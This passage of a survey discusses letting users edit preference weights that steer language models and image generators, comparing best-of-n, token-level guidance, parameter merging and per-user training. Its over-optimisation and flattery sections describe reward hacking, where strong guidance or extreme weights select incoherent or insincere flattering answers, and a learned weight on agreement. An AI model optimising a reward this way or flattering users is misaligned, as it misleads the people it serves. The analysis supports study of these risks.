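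Written profiles describe a user's preferences in sentences instead of numerical weights. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) describes a film recommender whose users can delete a wrong inference, such as a dislike of some subgenre, or add an interest in horror. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) suggests that users could also emphasise a mood or genre temporarily. Sentences are easier to edit than weights, but the language model that reads the profile determines how much each sentence counts, so users can't see the resulting trade-offs.

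People may hold back from editing if they can't predict what else a change will affect. Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitive User Interfaces*, asked ten people what they would change in app screens generated by a language model. The participants proposed 332 changes, but some said they wouldn't request a small change for fear the system would redesign everything.

A direct test of control would let people edit one weight, then show them responses from before and after the edit without saying which is which. The edit works if they can pick out the response with more of the named quality and see no change in its other qualities. The experiments on PReF, pragmatic feature preferences and *From Weights to Words* instead measured whether people liked the results, whether a model recovered or predicted their preferences, and how much effort it took.

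### Settings in deployed assistants

ChatGPT already has controls that look like editable weights. Ratnam (2025) reports in *New ChatGPT Personality Settings Allow Users to Adjust Warmth, Enthusiasm, Emoji Use* that OpenAI announced settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji on 19 December 2025. Users can set each to "more", "less" or "default", and another setting controls headings and lists. Komando (2026) writes in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader* that the settings were still available in October 2026 and that most people have never opened them.

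OpenAI chose these qualities, and the user starts from "default" rather than from an estimate of their own taste, so the settings don't show any inferred preferences that the user could correct. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a research system for writers that comes closer, because it automatically discovers stylistic dimensions for each prompt and provides sliders for them. However, the sliders adjust the current draft and don't display a learned profile. A brief search in October 2026 found no widely used assistant that shows people weights learned from their choices, though one may exist.

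ChatGPT users can choose one of seven personalities, but they can't tell from that setting alone how the next answer will sound. Saved memories or custom instructions that conflict with the personality can weaken or change its style, as 24 Канал's *Як налаштувати особистість ChatGPT під ваші потреби* explains. For emails, code and résumés, ChatGPT follows the request instead of the personality, which is probably what most people want in a job application.

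## What happens when a system acts on a user's weights?

A system can use a user's edited weights to choose among finished answers, steer an answer as the language model writes it, or change the language model itself. These methods differ in how much work each new set of weights requires and how reliably an edit has its intended effect.

### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-n is the simplest route. Suppose a chatbot writes three answers to a prompt, and the system scores each for accuracy and warmth.

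| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Reward, weights (1, 1) | Reward, weights (3, 1) | Reward, weights (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 11 | **29** | 15 |
| B | 7 | 6 | **13** | 27 | 25 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 12 | 20 | **28** |

With equal weights, the user gets answer B. Tripling the weight on accuracy switches the choice to A, and tripling the weight on warmth switches it to C.

The output changes in jumps. If the weight on accuracy stays at 1, B wins for any warmth weight between 0.5 and 1.5. Raising the warmth weight from 0.6 to 1.4 therefore changes nothing, but raising it from 1.4 to 1.6 switches the output to C, which scores 3 points lower on accuracy and 2 higher on warmth. No weight can produce an answer warmer than C, because the chatbot didn't write one. Some compromises also can't win. For example, a fourth answer with 5 for accuracy and 7 for warmth would lose to B or C under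 any positive weights.

Unlike the other routes, best-of-n guarantees that raising the weight on one feature never selects an answer that scores lower on that feature, as long as the candidates stay the same.

New weights require no training, and a system that has stored the scores can re-rank old candidates with simple arithmetic. However, the chatbot has to write multiple answers to every prompt. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of 3 answers is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 16 is 1.8 above and the best of 256 is 2.8 above. Going from 16 to 256 therefore takes 16 times as much computing and gains only about one standard deviation. Still, when Barreto and colleagues ran a test with synthetic users, the advantage of personal weights over an ordinary reward model kept growing as they added candidates.

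### Guiding the answer token by token

A system can also apply the reward while the language model is writing. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *T-POP* (2025), Qu, Zhang and colleagues give each candidate for the next token the score

p + ω·r

where p is the language model's own probability for the token, r is the user's reward for the text including that token, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. The system adds the token with the highest score and moves on to the next. This invented example has three candidates.

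| Token | p | r | Score, ω = 0 | Score, ω = 1 | Score, ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | **0.6** | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | **0.8** | 2.8 |
| Third | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.701 | **3.501** |

Moderate guidance picks a plausible token that the user should like better. Strong guidance picks one with almost no probability under the language model, because p can't exceed 1 and the reward outweighs it. The overall size of the weights therefore matters in token-level guidance, where multiplying every weight by 5 has the same effect as multiplying ω by 5. The same change makes no difference to best-of-n.

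T-POP learns the reward from a user's choices between pairs of answers, without changing the language model. Qu and colleagues tested it on three small open models, with GPT-4o simulating users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting text. GPT-4o also judged the results, and preferred answers guided by T-POP to unguided ones 94.2% of the time. Just asking for the quality in the prompt won 88.6% of comparisons, averaged over the same settings.

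The reward in T-POP is a single network for one user, with no separate features to edit. GenARM, an earlier method that Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe in *PARM*, trains a separate reward model for each quality. Each of these is itself a language model that gives probabilities for the next token, and the system combines them as

P(next token) ∝ p_base × p_accuracy^(α₁/β) × p_warmth^(α₂/β)

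where α₁ and α₂ are the user's weights and a smaller β makes the guidance stronger. Suppose β is 1 and the base model is undecided between two words. The accuracy model gives the first word 30% and the warmth model gives it 80%. A user who cares only about accuracy gets the first word 30% of the time, one who cares only about warmth gets it 80% of the time, and one who weights both at one half gets it 57% of the time.

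Changing the weights takes no extra computation, but generating each token requires running the base model and every reward model. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) also assigns one token-level reward model to each objective. Lin and colleagues argue that separately trained reward models can conflict when a system combines them, so the text may not match the user's weights.

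### Giving the weights to a model as input

PARM replaces the separate reward models with one that takes the user's weights α as input. The weights change the reward model's parameters:

θ(α) = θ₀ + s·B·W(α)·A

θ₀ is a table of pretrained parameters, s is a constant, A and B are thin tables learned in training, and W(α) is a small square table that a linear layer computes from the weights. If θ₀ is 4,096 by 4,096 and W is 8 by 8, the weights only have to determine 64 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Lin and colleagues report that the guided text followed the weights more closely than with existing methods and cost less to generate. A reward model with 7 billion parameters could guide a language model with 65 billion, which nobody had to retrain. *UniARM* (2026) also uses a single reward model, but turns a verbal description of each quality into a vector and feeds in the weighted sum of these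 vectors.

Developers can instead train the language model itself to respond to a user's weights, for example by writing them into the prompt. Changing the weights then requires no retraining, and each answer needs only one model, but the initial training takes a lot of compute. The personalised Llama in PRISM-X works in a similar way, and returning participants rated it only slightly above the version trained on everyone's pooled choices.

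A model that receives weights as input has to learn what they mean, so raising the weight on warmth isn't guaranteed to make its answers warmer. Like LoRe, PARM requires nonnegative weights that sum to one, so a user can't tell it to avoid warmth.

### Mixing the parameters of several models

Rewarded Soups, another method in Lin and colleagues' comparison, trains one language model per reward and then averages their parameters. For a user who gives accuracy a quarter of the weight and warmth three quarters, every parameter of the merged model is

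0.25 × (its value in the accuracy model) + 0.75 × (its value in the warmth model)

The merged model takes no more compute to run than an ordinary one. But the developer must first train a language model for every reward, and users with different weights need different merged copies.

Averaging the parameters of two models can produce a model whose behaviour is not the average of theirs. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b will multiply it by 4 in total if a = 4 and b = 1, or if a = 1 and b = 4. Averaging those two networks gives a = b = 2.5, which multiplies the input by 6.25. Starting every model from the same pretrained parameters limits such errors by keeping the models close together, but it doesn't rule them out.

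FaST avoids mixing by training a separate language model for each user. Thonet and colleagues generate several responses with the model, rank them by the user's weighted features, train the model on the ranking and repeat. The training can run on the user's own device, which keeps their choices private. However, the model has to be trained again each time the user edits the weights.

| Method | Trained in advance, for k features | Run for each answer | Work after an edit |
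|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | The features | Language model, n times | Re-rank the candidates |
| GenARM | k reward models | Language model and k reward models | Change k numbers |
| PARM | One reward model | Language model and one reward model | Change k numbers |
| Language model with weights as input | One language model | Language model | Change k numbers |
| Rewarded Soups | k language models | Merged language model | Merge again |
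| FaST | Little beyond finding the features | User's own language model | Train again |

### Personalising images

In *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), Bai, Hu and colleagues test the whole chain more fully, from real people's choices to weights to newly generated images. They compress 512 visual attributes, such as art style and colour palette, into 50 dimensions. A network scores images on each dimension, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of the scores. As in Reward Basis Decomposition, the weights combine a part that everyone shares with a personal deviation.

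The image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, turns random noise into a picture. The method, PAT, leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the starting noise over 30 steps to raise the user's reward.

Bai and colleagues first tested whether they could recover known weights. They invented five users who judge images by five existing scores, including colourfulness and a match with the prompt, and fitted each user's weights to 100 choices. The cosine similarity between the fitted and true weights ranged from 0.869 to 0.990. Nonnegative weights tend to point in similar directions, so a high similarity doesn't by itself show good recovery. For comparison, the last column shows the similarity that a guess of five equal weights would achieve.

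| Invented user | Fitted weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cares equally about all five scores | 0.869 | 1.000 |
| Slightly uneven weights | 0.870 | 0.992 |
| More uneven weights | 0.883 | 0.969 |
| Cares mainly about two scores | 0.990 | 0.742 |
| Cares most about one score, less about others | 0.939 | 0.868 |

For three of the five users, guessing the weights would have been more accurate than fitting them. The method recovers strong preferences well but mild ones badly. For the third user, it estimated the weight on aesthetic appeal as 0 when the true value was 0.11, and another weight as 0.44 when the true value was 0.22. It still predicted 88.7% of this user's test choices, but the profile the user would see wrongly implies indifference to aesthetic appeal.

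The researchers then fitted weights to 631 real users of Pick-a-Pic, a website where people compare generated images. Personal weights predicted about 77% of held-out choices, compared with about 70% for shared weights, a far larger gain than anyone found on Community Alignment. Visual taste may vary more than taste in chatbot answers, and the study selected the users who had made the most comparisons. The website may also have inflated the gain, because it kept the preferred image on screen and replaced the other. If comparisons that share an image ended up in both the training and test data, the weights could partly reflect which images a user liked.

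The researchers tested generation by having GPT-5.5 write a profile of each user's taste from ten of their past choices and use it to judge new images. GPT-5.5 preferred PAT's images to the unmodified generator's 63.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for images made by adding a written profile to the prompt. Four general measures of image quality showed no consistent change, so PAT's advantage didn't come from making every image look better. But no users judged the images, and the researchers didn't compare them with images made for someone else's weights.

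They also varied the weights by hand while keeping the prompt fixed. More weight on colourfulness gave more vivid, saturated pictures, though the paper shows only selected examples.

### Why extreme weights are risky

A feature is an imperfect measurement. The model learned it from ordinary responses, where high scores usually go with real quality, but a system that searches for the highest score will also find responses that score higher than they should.

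Changing the weights can expose an error that was harmless under the original weights. Suppose the chatbot in the best-of-three example writes a fourth answer, D, made up almost entirely of compliments. The scorer gives D 1 for accuracy and 11 for warmth, although the user would find it insincere. With equal weights, D scores 12 and loses to B, which scores 13. With weights (1, 3), D scores 34 and beats C, which scores 28. Good results with the original weights therefore don't show that a reward model's weights are safe to change.

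The search method also matters. If the chatbot writes an answer like D once in a thousand attempts, one will appear among 3 candidates 0.3% of the time and among 256 candidates 23% of the time. Token-level guidance and training can push the model towards such an answer, so they don't depend on it appearing by chance. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares optimisation through parameters, selection and prompts, and uses a small worked example to show that the behaviour each method favours depends on where the scoring error is. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that personal rewards are especially exposed, because they are based on little feedback from a narrow range of situations.

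Qu and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they varied the strength ω in T-POP. They measured the results with ArmoRM, a reward model that T-POP doesn't optimise. Scores rose sharply between ω = 0 and ω = 0.1, peaked at 1, and fell at 2 and 5. The researchers attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the system increases the reward at the expense of coherent text.

This is like multiplying all of a user's weights by the same number, so it doesn't show what happens when a user raises one weight with a slider and leaves the others alone. A better experiment would multiply a single feature's weight by 2, 5 and 10, then have people rate both the quality the feature is named for and the answer as a whole. The slider's maximum should be the point beyond which the feature's score keeps rising but people's ratings don't.

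*PIRA* (2025) lists two common remedies for over-optimisation. One keeps the output close to what the model would have written anyway, and the other makes the reward model more robust, for instance by combining several reward models. The first remedy makes personalisation harder because it also limits how far users can move the output towards what they asked for.

### The case for user control

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), Gârbacea argues that a single default is not neutral, because it favours the majority's tastes. She wants users to be able to view, correct and delete what a system has inferred about them, and the preferences they set themselves to override inferred ones.

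Kirk and colleagues made a similar case in *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), before they built PRISM. They list autonomy among the benefits of personalisation, provided that users hold enough of the power. They also note that adjusting a system takes effort, and they would be especially concerned if minority communities had to make that effort for the system to meet their needs.

### One-sided information, flattery and weakened safety

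A system that learns from choices tends to give people more of what they already chose. Users can only judge the answers they see, so their later choices may confirm the weights the system started with. *Personalisation within bounds* warns that this could reinforce people's biases and divide society into groups with little common information. The evidence comes mostly from social media and recommender systems, and editable weights might work differently. Gârbacea accepts the risk but replies that averaging narrows opinion too. She cites research in which heavy use of language models was followed by a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. That increase can't be attributed to averaged preferences, since using a language model changes people's writing in many other ways.

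Flattery complicates the choice between inferred and edited weights. If someone tends to pick answers that agree with them, the system will fit a positive weight on agreement, even if they would never ask to be flattered. Letting them see and lower that weight would protect them from flattery, but the same control would let another user raise it.

Inferred weights can also weaken safety without anyone intending it. LMArena's voters strongly penalised refusals, and a system that fitted weights to such votes would learn to penalise them too. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight personalisation methods on three datasets and found that personalisation can introduce up to 20% "safety misalignment". That figure is the worst case measured, not a typical one.

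A readable profile is also a privacy risk. Gârbacea notes that systems can infer political views or health conditions from preferences that seem innocuous. Clearly named weights make such inferences easier for anyone else who gains access to the profile.

### Who decides, and about what?

*Personalisation within bounds* divides decisions between three levels:

1. The company that provides the model blocks content that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence.
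2. That company, or the one that builds an application on the model, adds its own restrictions and requirements. For example, it might require several viewpoints on whether to legalise cannabis.
3. Users set their own preferences within those limits.

No level can override the one above it. A user could choose a rude or sarcastic assistant, but not one that explains how to make a bomb. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that this gives model providers great power, because their restrictions bind every application built on the model.

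Gârbacea instead divides behaviours by whom they affect. She would leave style, tone, length and format to users, because these mainly affect the person who sets them. Standards for factual accuracy and for content that could harm others would stay the same for everyone. She would allow personalisation on value-laden topics and in emotionally charged situations only with safeguards. The two proposals can be combined, since the first settles who may decide and hers suggests what to leave open.

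### Turning the limits into controls

Neither proposal includes a method for enforcing such limits in a weighted sum. Locking a quality's weight doesn't protect that quality, because the weight's effect depends on its size relative to the other weights. Suppose a developer locks the weight on accuracy at 1 to make accuracy non-negotiable. In the best-of-three example, a user who raises the weight on warmth from 1 to 3 still switches the choice from B to C, and accuracy falls from 7 to 4.

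A fixed minimum score works better. If the system discards every answer that scores below 6 for accuracy, only A and B remain, and the user who triples warmth gets B. *One Adapts to Any* suggests a similar approach for safety, in which a shared model filters out unsafe answers regardless of the personal reward. However, how well a minimum works depends on how good the scorer is, and the developer has to decide what happens when no answer passes. A minimum is also harder to apply during token-level guidance, because a half-written answer may not yet contain its mistake.

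Another option is to limit the range of each weight. Capping the weight on warmth at 1.4 times the weight on accuracy would keep B as the choice in this example, but with other candidates the choice could switch at a lower ratio. The cap has to apply to the ratio because a user can get the same result by lowering the weight on accuracy. Ranges can also be one-sided. To keep users from increasing flattery, a developer could let them lower the weight on agreement from its default but not raise it.

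Finally, developers can let users reweight only low-risk features, as Movva and colleagues recommend for formatting. This is the easiest option to defend, but it assumes that the features are independent. If short answers tend to leave out warnings, users who choose shorter answers may also get less safe ones. A feature's risk can also depend on the request. Extra warmth does no harm in a birthday speech, but if someone asks whether to put their savings into a friend's business, it may encourage them to do so when they shouldn't. A single warmth weight would apply to both requests, so a developer would need to restrict it by situation or also set a minimum for accuracy.
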